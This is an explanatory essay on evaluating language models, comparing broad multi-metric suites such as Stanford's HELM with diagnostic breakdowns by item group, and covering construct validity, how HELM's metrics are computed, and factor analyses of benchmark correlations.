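# Breadth of metrics and diagnosis of failures in language model evaluation

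## What a benchmark score summarises and what a diagnosis needs

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. The same model can answer exam questions, summarise reports and write code, so describing how good it is takes some work. Researchers, developers and buyers mostly rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with rules for marking the answers. An evaluation suite is a group of benchmarks that people run and report together.

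Some suites are designed for breadth. They measure many properties of a model, such as its accuracy, tolerance of misspelt questions, fairness to speakers of different dialects, and speed. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) describes one such suite, Stanford University's HELM, which takes seven kinds of measurement across its main tests. Other suites are designed for diagnosis, which means finding out where a model fails and why. Measuring more properties sometimes improves diagnosis, but a developer can have results for a dozen properties and still not know what to fix.

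### From single answers to a table of results

The smallest unit of a benchmark is the item, which is one question or task with a rule for scoring the answer. In one anatomy item from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, the model must name the body's ability to keep its normal state. It scores 1 for choosing "homeostasis" and 0 for choosing any of the other three options. A scenario is a use of the model, such as answering anatomy questions, that evaluators test with a set of items.

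A metric is a rule that turns the model's outputs on a set of items into a number for one property. Liang and colleagues illustrate this with a row of metrics for the same set of anatomy questions. Exact match is 0.571, meaning that the model got 57.1% of the questions right. It falls to 0.551 under disturbances such as typos and to 0.524 under changes such as a switch of dialect. Calibration error, the average gap between how confident the model is and how often it is right, is 0.221. The row also includes running time.

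A table of benchmark results summarises a much larger table, with a row for every item, a column for every model and a mark in each cell. Averaging down a column gives a model's accuracy on one scenario. Repeating this for every scenario and metric gives a grid of numbers for each model. Averaging over the grid gives an aggregate score, a single number that combines results over many items, scenarios or metrics. Leaderboards usually rank models by an aggregate score.

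Averaging can hide changes in the scores of individual items. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) gives the simplest case, in which a change in test conditions raises one item's score by 0.20 and lowers another's by 0.20, so the average change is zero. Let d be the change in an item's score. The net change is the mean of d, and the item instability is the mean of |d|, which ignores direction. The paper computes both for an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues added irrelevant text to benchmark items. Over 32 pairings of a model with a benchmark, the median size of the net change was 0.0068, under one percentage point, while the median item instability was 0.0678, about ten times as much. Some of that instability could be ordinary variation between runs, and only repeated runs of the unaltered items would show how much.

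Every evaluation run produces a score for each item, but evaluators routinely discard these scores once they have the aggregate, according to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026). Later researchers then have to work from averages. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fits one statistical model to scores from many benchmarks, and it uses averages because item results are missing for so many of them. As the paper notes, if a benchmark were split arbitrarily into two halves of similar difficulty, it would count double in the analysis, although no model's answers had changed. Item results can be preserved, and the 2026 paper comes with OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models.

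### Three reasons to evaluate

The value of a mark discarded in a summary score depends on the purpose of the test. Researchers in language technology recognised this in the 1990s, when their systems were translators, speech recognisers and database interfaces. Hirschman and Thompson's *Overview of Evaluation in Speech and Natural Language Processing* distinguishes three purposes.

Performance evaluation compares similar systems, such as two speech recognisers or two generations of one. It needs a common measure, such as the share of words a recogniser gets wrong against a human transcript. Adequacy evaluation determines whether a system will do what a particular user needs, how well and at what cost. It follows the example of consumer magazines, which test cars and leave readers to choose for themselves. Diagnostic evaluation shows how a system performs on each type of input it might receive.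 Developers of the time wrote large test suites in which they tried to cover every elementary linguistic phenomenon and the most likely combinations. Some suites included deliberately invalid sentences. Developers reran the suite after each change to the system to check that the change had its intended effect and no other.

For language models, the classification consists of item groups, which are subsets of items that share a skill, topic, language or other feature. A model's capability profile is the set of its scores on all the groups. A weakness is a group on which the model scores reliably lower than it does on the other groups, or lower than a stated standard.

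Hirschman and Thompson warn that such profiles are unlikely to be much use, as they stand, for the other two purposes. A test suite need not contain linguistic phenomena in the proportions that real users produce, and a buyer who knows that a system is good at one thing and bad at another still may not know whether it suits the job. Crouch, Gaizauskas and Netter (1995), in *Report of the Study Group on Assessment and Evaluation*, written for the European Commission, reach a similar conclusion about test data. Material for judging adequacy should be realistic and representative, but these requirements are weaker for diagnostic material, which may be carefully constructed to pinpoint one failing. For example, a hundred questions about leap years would be a good test of whether a chatbot understands leap years, even though they would not represent what people usually ask it.

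Both documents draw on the work of Karen Spärck Jones and Julia Galliers at Cambridge. Galliers and Spärck Jones (1993) concluded in *Evaluating natural language processing systems* that evaluators had to take far more account of a system's task and setting. A year later, in *Towards Better NLP System Evaluation*, Spärck Jones wrote that there are "no magic numbers encapsulating performance". An evaluator should begin by asking who wants to know, and for what. Her example is an imaginary program that teaches architecture students to design houses. A department head who wants to know whether it teaches well might measure how long students take to reach an acceptable design. Someone concerned only with the program's language interface needs a different evaluation.

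She also described a trade-off that evaluators still face. Testing a whole system from end to end is the least problematic approach, but also the least analytic. Testing a component is more analytic, but the boundary around the component may be artificial. A language model has no separate parser or dictionary to test, so much of the analysis depends on how evaluators choose and group test items.

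A dispute from that period about generic systems, which are built for no particular task, matters more now because language models are about as generic as a system can be. Spärck Jones and Galliers held that nobody could meaningfully evaluate a generic system until it was applied to a task. Walter disagreed in *Evaluating Natural Language Processing Systems*, a 1998 review that shares its title with their book. She thought their own method could go a long way towards mapping a generic system's limits, and so show which kinds of task it might suit.

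Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, takes a position close to Walter's. He writes that a system scoring 80% is probably better than one scoring 50%, but that neither is any good if the items were trivially easy. He prefers to infer capabilities, such as the largest maze a system can reliably solve, because these should stay the same when the mix of easy and hard items changes. To do this, the evaluator must understand in some detail what each item requires. Walter and Burden seem to be right about faults, since a model that can't put two dates in order will have that problem in every task that involves ordering dates. But Spärck Jones and Galliers have the better case on fitness, because how much the fault matters depends entirely on the task.

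### Two models with the same score

In a hypothetical example, two models are evaluated on a benchmark of 1,000 items, of which 600 test arithmetic, 300 test reading and 100 test reasoning about dates.

| Items | Number | Model A correct | Model B correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic | 600 | 480 (80%) | 516 (86%) |
| Reading | 300 | 240 (80%) | 264 (88%) |
| Dates | 100 | 80 (80%) | 20 (20%) |
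| All | 1,000 | 800 (80%) | 800 (80%) |
| All, with typos added | 1,000 | 760 (76%) | 760 (76%) |

Model B is very poor at date questions. It gets 60 fewer of them right than model A, but 36 more arithmetic questions and 24 more reading questions, so the two models have the same overall score. Suppose the evaluator now adds a second metric, robustness, by putting typos into every question and measuring accuracy again. Each model loses 5% of its 800 correct answers, or 40, and both score 76%. The evaluator now has twice as many scores but still can't see model B's problem with dates, which a breakdown of the original answers by group would show.

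The same answers serve the three purposes differently. For comparison, the two models tie on this mix of items. The score indicates fitness for a use only if the mix matches that use. In a scheduling assistant where 50% of requests depend on dates, 30% on reading and 20% on arithmetic, model B would probably get about 54% right, compared with 80% for model A. Model B would be the better choice for reading alone. A developer looking for what to fix needs the row for dates.

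Adding a metric measures another property over the same set of items, while breaking results down by item measures the same property on parts of that set. Either can expose a fault that the other misses. For example, a third model might score 80% in every group but lose half its correct answers when typos are added to the questions. The robustness metric would reveal this fault, but a breakdown of ordinary accuracy by topic would not.

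Additional metrics and breakdowns by question type can also be more informative together. If all 40 answers that model A lost to typos were on date questions, its score on dates would have dropped from 80% to 40%, while its overall robustness would still be 76%. An evaluator would need to break down the robustness score by question type to see that drop. But metrics and breakdowns also draw on the same limited money and attention. Asking 1,000 questions again with typos costs roughly as much as asking 1,000 new questions about dates, and reporting seven metrics for three groups gives readers 21 numbers per model.

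The argument for using many metrics is that people want more from a model than correct answers, and that qualities nobody measures get neglected. In *Language Models are Changing AI*, Bommasani, Liang and Lee want evaluators to measure accuracy, fairness, toxicity and other qualities in the same contexts where they expect people to use the model, so that the trade-offs are visible.

A broader set of results is harder to use. Liang and colleagues concede that their grid of results has serious drawbacks, because it yields no simple ranking and could overload a reader who has to act on it. A wider grid also doesn't guarantee that any cell corresponds to a single fault. Liang and colleagues present broad evaluation as a complement to small tests of specific behaviours, and suggest that it could guide the design of those tests.

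### Construct validity

The row for dates groups questions by label, so it doesn't identify why model B scored 20% on them. If the scoring rule accepted only "2024-03-05" and model B wrote "5 March 2024", the score would reflect the format of its answers, and a developer who trained it on calendars would be wasting time.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for qualities they could not observe directly, such as personality, and Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote the classic account of it in 1955. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) applies it to language models by treating a benchmark as a chain of steps. Researchers choose a phenomenon, such as multi-step mathematical reasoning, pick a task to represent it, such as school word problems, score the answers with a metric, and then make a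 claim about the phenomenon. A flaw in any step undermines the claim. For instance, questions from an exam that forbids calculators use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score on them does not predict how well a model will handle larger numbers.

Bean and colleagues worked with 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity, even counting those whose authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In 61.2%, the phenomenon being tested was a composite of several abilities, and 21.1% required an output format that could itself cause a model to fail. These shares are approximate because reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately (a chance-corrected score of .524, where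 1 is perfect agreement). The sample also excludes benchmarks that companies released without formal review. The recommendations include measuring each component of a composite ability separately and analysing models' errors, both of which would also help diagnose faults.

Correlations between benchmark scores provide another check. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains this with two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath. If both measure mathematical ability, models' scores on them should correlate, which is convergent validity. They should also correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on a history or geography quiz, which is discriminant validity. If every benchmark correlates equally well with every other, the correlations give no evidence that MATH and FrontierMath measure mathematical ability in particular, and the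 scores may reflect only a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

An evaluator can test for a single weakness more directly. *Coherent Approaches to Evaluation*, a report of a talk by Spärck Jones, distinguishes an investigation, which establishes how a system performs, from an experiment, which tests what would happen if something were different. The table above reports an investigation. An experiment would give model B the same date questions with multiple-choice answers, so that it never has to write a date. If its score jumps, the format was probably the problem, but if it stays near 20%, the case for a real weakness with dates is much stronger.

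## Choosing which properties to measure, with HELM as the main case

The choice of what to measure limits what an evaluator can diagnose later. A suite with no date questions, for example, could not have revealed model B's trouble with dates. Evaluators used to mostly collect existing datasets and score each one by its usual metric, which was nearly always accuracy. Liang and colleagues instead began HELM by listing the uses and properties that a complete evaluation would cover. They chose a subset they could feasibly test and published an account of what was missing. Then they measured every chosen property in every chosen scenario, as far as they could.

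### From a list of possibilities to a grid

A HELM scenario combines a task, a domain and a language. The domain covers what kind of text it is, who produced it and when. For example, a scenario could be answering questions about clinical notes that doctors write today in English. Liang and colleagues listed tasks by going through the research tracks of ACL 2022, a large conference on language technology. They kept the tasks that ordinary users meet directly: question answering, information retrieval (ranking passages for a search query), summarisation, sentiment analysis and toxicity detection. They also added a mixed group of classification tasks. Datasets for all these tasks became the 16 core scenarios, nine of them for question answering.

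Some of these choices made HELM less useful for diagnosis. Keeping only user-facing tasks excluded natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), which Liang and colleagues acknowledge is often used for diagnosis. They also aimed to cover tasks, domains and languages separately, because they lacked the resources to test every combination. They point out that this risks missing a fault that appears only in a combination, such as poor toxicity detection on text by a marginalised group.

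HELM compiled its list of properties from the topics that AI conferences advertise, which gave 32, from accuracy to emotional intelligence. It then kept those that an outsider could measure from a model's outputs and probabilities, without knowing how the model was built or what product it would go into. This ruled out privacy, explainability and user experience, among others, and left accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. The rule made sense for comparing models whose developers often disclosed very little. But it favours properties that are easy to measure from outside, which may not be the ones that help a developer find a fault.

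Liang and colleagues measured 98 of the 112 possible combinations of 16 scenarios and 7 metrics, or 87.5%. Eight of the missing combinations are for bias and toxicity on four multiple-choice scenarios, where the model writes no text to analyse. The other six are for calibration, robustness and fairness on the two summarisation scenarios. It is hard to say, for instance, how a model's summary should change when someone adds typos to the source article.

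HELM's list of what it leaves out runs to several pages. The core scenarios are all in English. Liang and colleagues also list medical, financial and customer-service text as gaps, although one of the small classification tasks involves adverse drug effects and another involves bank customers' queries. Bommasani and colleagues add copywriting, and metrics for how well people and models work together. Such a list has some diagnostic value because it stops readers from assuming that a model does well in areas the benchmark doesn't test.

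Liang and colleagues ran 30 models from 12 organisations through HELM. Earlier evaluations overlapped so little that the original papers for Google's T5 and a 52-billion-parameter Anthropic model had no test dataset in common. Before HELM, the average model had been tested on 17.9% of the core scenarios, and HELM raised this to 96.0%. Every model received the same prompts, usually with five worked examples, and the team repeated the tests with three different sets of examples. Testing the commercial models cost $38,001, and testing the open ones took about 19,500 GPU hours.

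### How HELM computes the seven metrics

**Accuracy** is the average score over the items in a scenario, but the scoring rule varies. Multiple-choice answers must match the key exactly. Free answers to questions about stories get partial credit for the words they share with a reference answer, and summaries get credit for the pairs of adjacent words they share with a reference summary.

**Calibration** compares a model's confidence with its success rate. If a well-calibrated model gives 1,000 answers with 70% confidence, about 700 should be right. HELM sorts the answers by confidence into ten bins of equal size. For bin i, let nᵢ be the number of answers, pᵢ the average confidence and aᵢ the share that are right. With n answers in total,

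calibration error = Σᵢ (nᵢ / n) × |pᵢ − aᵢ|

Suppose a model is 90% confident in half its answers and 50% confident in the rest, and gets 70% right in each half. It is overconfident by 0.20 in one half and underconfident by 0.20 in the other. Its calibration error is the average of the absolute values of these gaps, which is 0.20. Without the absolute values, the gaps would cancel to zero. Liang and colleagues include the absolute value in their general definition but omit it from the printed formula for real data, presumably by mistake. Even the correct formula discards the direction of the error, so a developer can't tell from the score whether to make the model more or less cautious.

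**Robustness** is accuracy in the worst case. Let Tⱼ(xᵢ) be version j of item i, and let m be the mark that the model earns on it. Then

robustness = (1 / n) × Σᵢ minⱼ m(Tⱼ(xᵢ))

In the core tests, the altered version of an item puts the text in lower case, contracts phrases such as "it is", misspells some words and adds extra spaces. A model gets credit for a right-or-wrong item only if it answers both the original and the altered version correctly. Robustness can never exceed accuracy, because the set of versions always includes the original.

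This is stricter than the robustness score in the earlier example of models A and B, which used only the altered questions. A model might get 80 of 100 items right in their original form and 80 right with typos, but only 70 right in both forms. Its robustness would be 70%, even though the typos did not lower its accuracy, because they turned ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right.

For two scenarios, yes-or-no questions and film reviews, Liang and colleagues could also use contrast sets, which are items that people have rewritten so that the right answer changes. Unlike typos, which shouldn't affect a model's answer, these edits test whether the model notices when the right answer has changed.

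The **fairness** metric uses the same worst-case calculation, but the alterations replace Standard American English words with African American English equivalents, or swap gendered terms and personal names. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that swapping words is a weak imitation of a dialect. When a dataset labels the social groups its texts mention or come from, they also report accuracy for each group.

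To measure **bias**, the evaluator counts the words associated with each group across all the outputs, whether or not the answers are right, and calculates how far the shares are from equal. If the outputs contain five male words and two female ones, the gender score is |5/7 − 1/2|, or 0.214, on a scale from 0 to 0.5. A variant counts only outputs that mention a given profession, such as mathematician. The calculation ignores the input, so a faithful summary of an article about two brothers would score as biased. Liang and colleagues suggest that future measures should separate bias in the source text from bias in the model.

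**Toxicity** is the share of outputs that Perspective API, an automatic classifier, rates as at least 50% likely to be toxic. **Efficiency** covers the time a model takes to respond, estimated for both the provider's equipment and standard hardware. It also covers the energy used and carbon emitted in training, where developers have released enough information to estimate them.

### Why HELM has both a grid and separate tests

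Earlier evaluators usually tested properties such as toxicity on datasets designed for that purpose. Liang and colleagues also measured toxicity on ordinary tasks, to expose trade-offs and because they worried that properties tested only on special datasets would be treated as less important.

HELM adds seven targeted evaluations, with 26 further scenarios, to give more detailed scientific insight into particular skills and risks than its grid of core scenarios and metrics was expected to provide. These evaluations cover language, knowledge, reasoning, copyright, disinformation, bias and toxicity. HELM keeps them separate from the core scenarios to make the results easier to interpret. One of the tests, WikiFact, asks a model to complete sentences such as "The capital of France is", which requires knowing a fact but very little reading or reasoning.

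The toxicity results show why a suite needs both core scenarios and targeted tests. On the core scenarios, models produced very little toxic text. The highest rates, between 2% and 3%, occurred on questions about stories. The targeted test used RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of sentence openings. When the opening was toxic, 15.7% of the continuations by Yandex's YaLM model were toxic, compared with 2.8% when it was not. The core results suggest that toxic text is rare in ordinary use, while the targeted results show that it is much more common after a toxic opening.

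Targeted tests can also help explain why two models perform differently. Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model and TNLG v2, a Microsoft and Nvidia model ten times larger, had similar accuracy on most scenarios. But when the models had to answer web users' questions from memory, TNLG v2 led by 38.5% to 28.7%. That gap could have had several causes, but TNLG v2 also led by 34.3% to 22.3% on WikiFact, a targeted test of factual knowledge. The most likely explanation is that the larger model had stored more facts.

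### Faults that appeared in single cells

Several of HELM's most striking results don't appear in a model's average scores. The models it tested are all obsolete now, but the results are a useful record of what a broad suite can detect.

| Model | Scenario | Ordinary accuracy | Result that exposed a fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TNLG v2 | NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 72.6% | 38.9% in the worst case with altered text |
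| OPT (175 billion parameters) | CivilComments (toxic comments), comments mentioning Black people | 51.3% | 8.8% in the worst case with altered text |
| OPT (175 billion parameters) | CivilComments, comments mentioning White people | 50.8% | 24.3% in the worst case with altered text |
| text-davinci-002 | RAFT (11 classification tasks) | 66.7% over all tasks | 40.8% on one task |
| GLM | IMDB (film reviews) | 95.6% | 86.9% in the worst case with contrast sets |

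TNLG v2 was the third most accurate model on NarrativeQA, so anyone choosing a model by accuracy might well have picked it. Its score there fell by 33.7 points in the robustness test, but this lowers its average across the 14 core scenarios with robustness scores by only 2.4 points. Liang and colleagues list the drop among their main findings but seem to lose sight of it later, when they write that they saw no especially large drops among the most accurate models on question answering. The score doesn't show what caused the drop, because the test applied all its text changes together. A developer would have to test them separately to learn whether the misspellings, the spaces or something else was responsible.

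Finding the problem with OPT, a model from Meta, required an even finer breakdown. OPT was about equally accurate on comments mentioning Black people and comments mentioning White people, but its robustness differed greatly between the two groups. Liang and colleagues consider this important because websites use such classifiers to decide which comments to remove.

OPT was close to chance on this task, where guessing gives 50%. A model that guessed separately on the original and altered versions of a comment would get both right 25% of the time, which is close to the 24.3% for comments mentioning White people. The 8.8% for comments mentioning Black people is far lower, so altering the text must have reversed OPT's answers much more often than random guessing would. This would happen if OPT called most of the original comments toxic and most of the altered ones harmless. The 8.8% is strong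 evidence that OPT's answers were unstable, but it doesn't mean that OPT got only 8.8% of the altered comments right.

OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was the most accurate model in HELM overall, but its average on RAFT was 19 points below that of GLM, from Tsinghua University. Liang and colleagues say that one task pulled down this average. On that task, which involved screening papers for a systematic review, text-davinci-002 scored 40.8%, while several other models reached 97.5%. This explains only part of the gap, because if RAFT's 11 tasks count equally, raising the score to 97.5% would add about five points to the average. The model had other weaknesses on RAFT that the average also does not show.

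On film reviews, automatic alterations such as typos lowered GLM's score by only 1.7 points, while the hand-written contrast sets lowered it by almost nine. An evaluator who used only the automatic alterations would have judged GLM very robust.

BBQ is a targeted test of social bias in question answering. Some of its questions are ambiguous because the text doesn't settle the answer, so a model may fall back on a stereotype. The three most accurate models were text-davinci-002 at 89.5%, T0++ at 48.4% and TNLG v2 at 44.9%. They were also the only models whose answers to ambiguous questions leaned towards common social prejudices. Multi-metric testing is meant to allow findings like this one, which came from comparing accuracy and bias across all the models on one scenario. However, the pattern rests on only three models. No other model exceeded 40% accuracy, and results from a model that can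 barely do a task are weak evidence of how its biases would affect a competent one.

These cases support the argument for breadth, since a suite with fewer scenarios or only one metric would have missed most of them. They also show that breadth leaves readers with a lot of work. With 98 cells for each of 30 models, the core grid can hold 2,940 numbers, not counting results for groups within a scenario. Someone has to notice an unusual result, check that it is real, and find out why it happened.

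### Performance and capability

Burden prefers inferring a model's capabilities to scoring its performance on a particular test. By his standard, HELM's core grid reports only performance. TNLG v2's 72.6% on NarrativeQA would rise or fall if the stories were easier or harder, and the grid includes no measure of their difficulty.

More metrics would not change this. In Burden's formal scheme, a system's response to an item can consist of several numbers, such as one for performance and one for safety, but inferring the capability behind them is a further step. More scenarios would help only up to a point, because the number of items needed for a given level of coverage grows exponentially with the number of ways in which tasks can vary. Three story lengths, three genres and three dialects give 27 combinations to test, and adding three levels of difficulty gives 81. HELM avoided this growth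 by covering tasks, domains and languages separately, so its results reveal little about the combinations.

Burden thinks this matters because people evaluate a system to predict how it will behave later, on items that may not resemble those in the test.

Liang and colleagues accept much of this. They warn that a model with poor results may still suit a particular use, and advise practitioners to begin with the scenarios and metrics closest to their needs. They also say that HELM's usefulness depends on its datasets measuring what they should, and they call on others to examine that assumption. Their targeted tests partly measure capability. The synthetic reasoning tasks, for example, use abstract symbols and simple language so that a model's general knowledge matters as little as possible.

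The better reply to Burden is that HELM's prompts and outputs are public. A researcher could label the NarrativeQA questions by passage length or by the number of events to connect, and look for where TNLG v2 began to fail, without running the model again. This would work only if the existing questions vary enough in these ways, and nobody wrote them for that purpose. Burden's distinction is therefore a serious objection to relying on the grid alone, but a much weaker one to using the published outputs.

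### HELM since 2022

HELM grew from one study into a software framework with many leaderboards, including some for medicine, finance and regulatory compliance. A late addition is *HELM Arabic* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which created HELM. It combines seven Arabic benchmarks. Six consist of exam questions and other question-answering or language tasks, and one covers safety. The announcement compares models by their score on each benchmark and their mean score. HELM Arabic gets its breadth from using several tests, whereas the 2022 grid also applied several metrics to each test.

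The leaderboard also shows how test conditions limit any diagnosis. Stanford CRFM turned off the optional "thinking" mode, in which a model reasons at length before it answers, and excluded models that always use it. A weakness on this leaderboard might disappear when the same model is tested with the mode on. The centre produced the leaderboard with the company Arabic.AI, whose model had the highest mean score and came first on six of the seven benchmarks. Anyone can check such a result by reading the individual requests and responses, as with other HELM leaderboards.

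HELM entered maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, according to its documentation, Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*. The term usually means that maintainers keep a project working but add little to it. Evaluators can still install the framework, run its benchmarks on a model of their choice and inspect each prompt and response.

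## Checking whether an added metric says anything new

To be worth the effort, an added metric should give readers information that the other metrics don't. One way to check is to see whether the models that do well on one metric also do well on another. For each scenario in HELM, Liang and colleagues calculated the correlation between pairs of metrics, such as accuracy and robustness, across all the models. A correlation of 1 means the two scores rise together in a straight line, 0 means they have no linear relationship, and −1 means one falls in a straight line as the other rises.

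### Which of HELM's metrics moved together

Accuracy, robustness and fairness were very strongly correlated in every scenario, but the relationship between accuracy and calibration varied, even between two tests of common sense. More accurate models were better calibrated on OpenBookQA, with a correlation above 0.8, but had larger calibration errors on HellaSwag, with a correlation above 0.85. A model's accuracy was therefore a good guide to its robustness but a poor guide to how far its confidence could be trusted.

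Models with better fairness scores tended to have worse gender bias, with an average correlation above 0.5. Some models also ranked differently on gender bias and toxicity. T0++ was the most toxic model in head-to-head comparisons but one of the three least gender-biased, and OpenAI's davinci was one of the four most gender-biased but among the less toxic.

Toxicity had almost no correlation with the other metrics on average, mainly because nearly every model's rate was close to zero. Low correlation is a weak reason to keep a metric, because a column of random numbers would also be uncorrelated with accuracy. An uncorrelated metric is informative only if models differ on it and those differences reappear when evaluators repeat the test.

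*HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) was a cheaper successor to HELM, released a year later. It dropped the robustness and fairness tests because those scores, "at least the simple ones", were well correlated with accuracy, and it dropped calibration because the probabilities needed to calculate it were no longer available for many newer models. It also ran each test with one set of worked examples instead of three. The simpler design left room for new scenarios in medicine, law and translation.

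Dropping metrics from HELM Lite was probably a good trade for ranking models but a worse one for diagnosis. For example, only the robustness score showed TNLG v2's collapse on questions about stories. Calibration was also one of the metrics that accuracy predicted least consistently, so redundancy was not why HELM Lite dropped it.

### Why robustness follows accuracy

HELM's definition of robustness guarantees part of the correlation, since a model gets credit only for items that it also answers correctly in their original form. Let A be its accuracy on the originals, and let b be the share of those correct answers that the alteration breaks. Its robust accuracy is then

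R = A × (1 − b)

Consider three hypothetical models:

| Model | Accuracy (A) | Correct answers that break (b) | Robust accuracy (R) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C | 40% | 5% | 38% |
| D | 60% | 20% | 48% |
| E | 80% | 10% | 72% |

The models rank in the same order on both scores, and the correlation between A and R is 0.97. Yet model D is four times as fragile as model C, which D's developer would probably want to know. An evaluator who looked only at the correlation might miss this and conclude that the robustness test was redundant.

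The correlation is high because the models differ much more in accuracy than in fragility. Accuracy doubles from model C to model E, while 1 − b only varies between 0.80 and 0.95. Model D would fall below model C on robustness only if the alterations broke about 37% of model D's correct answers.

Fragility can change the ranking more easily when models have similar accuracy. On HELM's film reviews, about nine models scored around 95%. GPT-NeoX, an open model from EleutherAI, was the second most accurate, but its score fell from 94.8% to 91.2% on altered text, which was enough to take it out of the top ten.

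The same formula applies to the fairness score. Liang and colleagues were surprised that fairness tracked accuracy so closely, and suspected that their way of measuring fairness was partly responsible. The formula supports their suspicion. It also lets evaluators use answers they already have to calculate the share of the score lost, b = 1 − R/A, which the correlation hides. On RAFT's classification tasks, text-davinci-002 fell from 66.7% to 40.0% under the fairness alterations, losing 40% of its score, while no other model dropped much.

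The correlation between benchmarks also depends on which models are tested. The research group Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Epoch AI warns that these figures depend heavily on the range of models. A model from 2019 will do worse than one from 2025 on almost any benchmark, so including both raises the correlations. HELM's models ranged from 350 million to 530 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which probably had a similar effect.

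### How factor analysis works

Twelve benchmarks have 66 pairwise correlations, which are hard to interpret by eye. Factor analysis models these correlations using a few factors, which are unobserved quantities that each influence several scores. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes two extremes. In one, each benchmark measures a separate, unrelated ability, which the paper calls the naive assumption behind many leaderboards. In the other, a single general ability accounts for everything the benchmarks have in common.

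The analysis starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The analyst first standardises each column, by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that a score shows how far a model is above or below the other models. The single-factor version then assumes that

zⱼ = λⱼ × f + eⱼ

where zⱼ is a model's standardised score on benchmark j, f is its level on the common factor, and eⱼ is whatever is specific to that benchmark, including noise. The number λⱼ is the benchmark's loading, or how strongly the factor influences it. If the specific parts are unrelated to each other, the correlation between benchmarks j and k must equal λⱼ × λₖ.

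If a single factor accounts for the correlations between benchmarks, an analyst can calculate each benchmark's loading on that factor from the correlations. Suppose that mathematics and coding scores correlate at 0.72, mathematics and history at 0.63, and coding and history at 0.56. The squared loading for mathematics is 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56, or 0.81, so its loading is 0.9. By the same method, coding has a loading of 0.8 and history 0.7. The squared loading is the share of a benchmark's variance that the factor explains. The factor explains 81% of the variance in mathematics scores but only 49% in history scores, so the history benchmark could add more new information. The remaining 51% could reflect either knowledge of history or noise.

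Real data never fit one factor exactly, so the analyst has to decide how many factors to keep. The usual tool is the eigenvalue, which measures how much variance a weighted combination of benchmarks captures, counting each benchmark's variance as 1. Kaiser's rule keeps combinations with an eigenvalue above 1. Parallel analysis, which is often stricter, generates random tables of the same size as the real one and keeps only the combinations whose eigenvalues exceed those from the random tables.

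*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), for example, analyzes Artificial Analysis leaderboard scores for 96 model configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting) on 12 benchmarks. The largest eigenvalue was 9.53, which is 79.4% of the total variance of 12 and above the chance level of 1.79. The next was 0.91, below its chance level of 1.57, so both rules kept one factor.

Reports of such results often mix two kinds of percentage. Zhu's 79.4% is a share of all the variance, including noise. Zhu also fitted three factors, and the first accounted for 74.5% of the common variance, which is the variance that the three factors explain together. A factor's share of the common variance can be high even if the factors explain little of the variance in the scores.

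### One factor or several

Other recent data look similar. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks from the same leaderboard. Parallel analysis kept one factor, which explained 75% of the total variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that one factor explained almost 70% of the variance in another large collection of results, although up to three factors exceeded the chance level.

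Studies differ in how many factors they find behind language models' benchmark scores. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) recovered eight factors from 60 models and 44 tasks, and gave them names such as "long-document comprehension" and "precision and fidelity". These factors often grouped tasks differently from the usual labels. GPQA and TriviaQA are both question-answering tests, but GPQA was grouped with graduate-level reasoning and TriviaQA with understanding long documents. Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors in results from HELM, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Ilić and Gignac (2024) reported a single general factor.

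| Study | Models | Benchmarks or tasks | How the number was chosen | Factors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Parallel analysis | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Test of a structure set in advance | 1 general |
| *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* | 4,395 | 19 | Parallel analysis | 5 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and a threshold of 85% of variance | 8 |
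| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | Parallel analysis | 1 |

The rule for counting factors can't explain all of this disagreement, because parallel analysis alone gave answers of one, three and five. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflict between the earlier studies partly to tests that were not diverse enough. That seems right, because a set of benchmarks without summarisation or dialogue cannot reveal a factor for either. Sample size matters too. Chance produces smaller eigenvalues in a table with thousands of models, so parallel analysis keeps weaker factors. The number of factors therefore depends on which models and tests are included, and is a poor guide to how many abilities language models have.

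The general factor may also reflect model size rather than ability. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Kearns of Oxford analysed 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles. The largest factor accounted for 72% of the common variance and tracked model size, which explained 47% of the differences between models on that factor. When Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicted, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

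Kearns concludes that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for size. His figures support the weaker claim that size inflates it, since three quarters of the average correlation remained after adjusting for size. His preferred model includes size and reduces the largest factor's share from 72% to 41%, but it also rescales the scores to allow for guessing and upper limits. A version with the rescaling but no term for size also gave 41%, so the drop can't be evidence about size.

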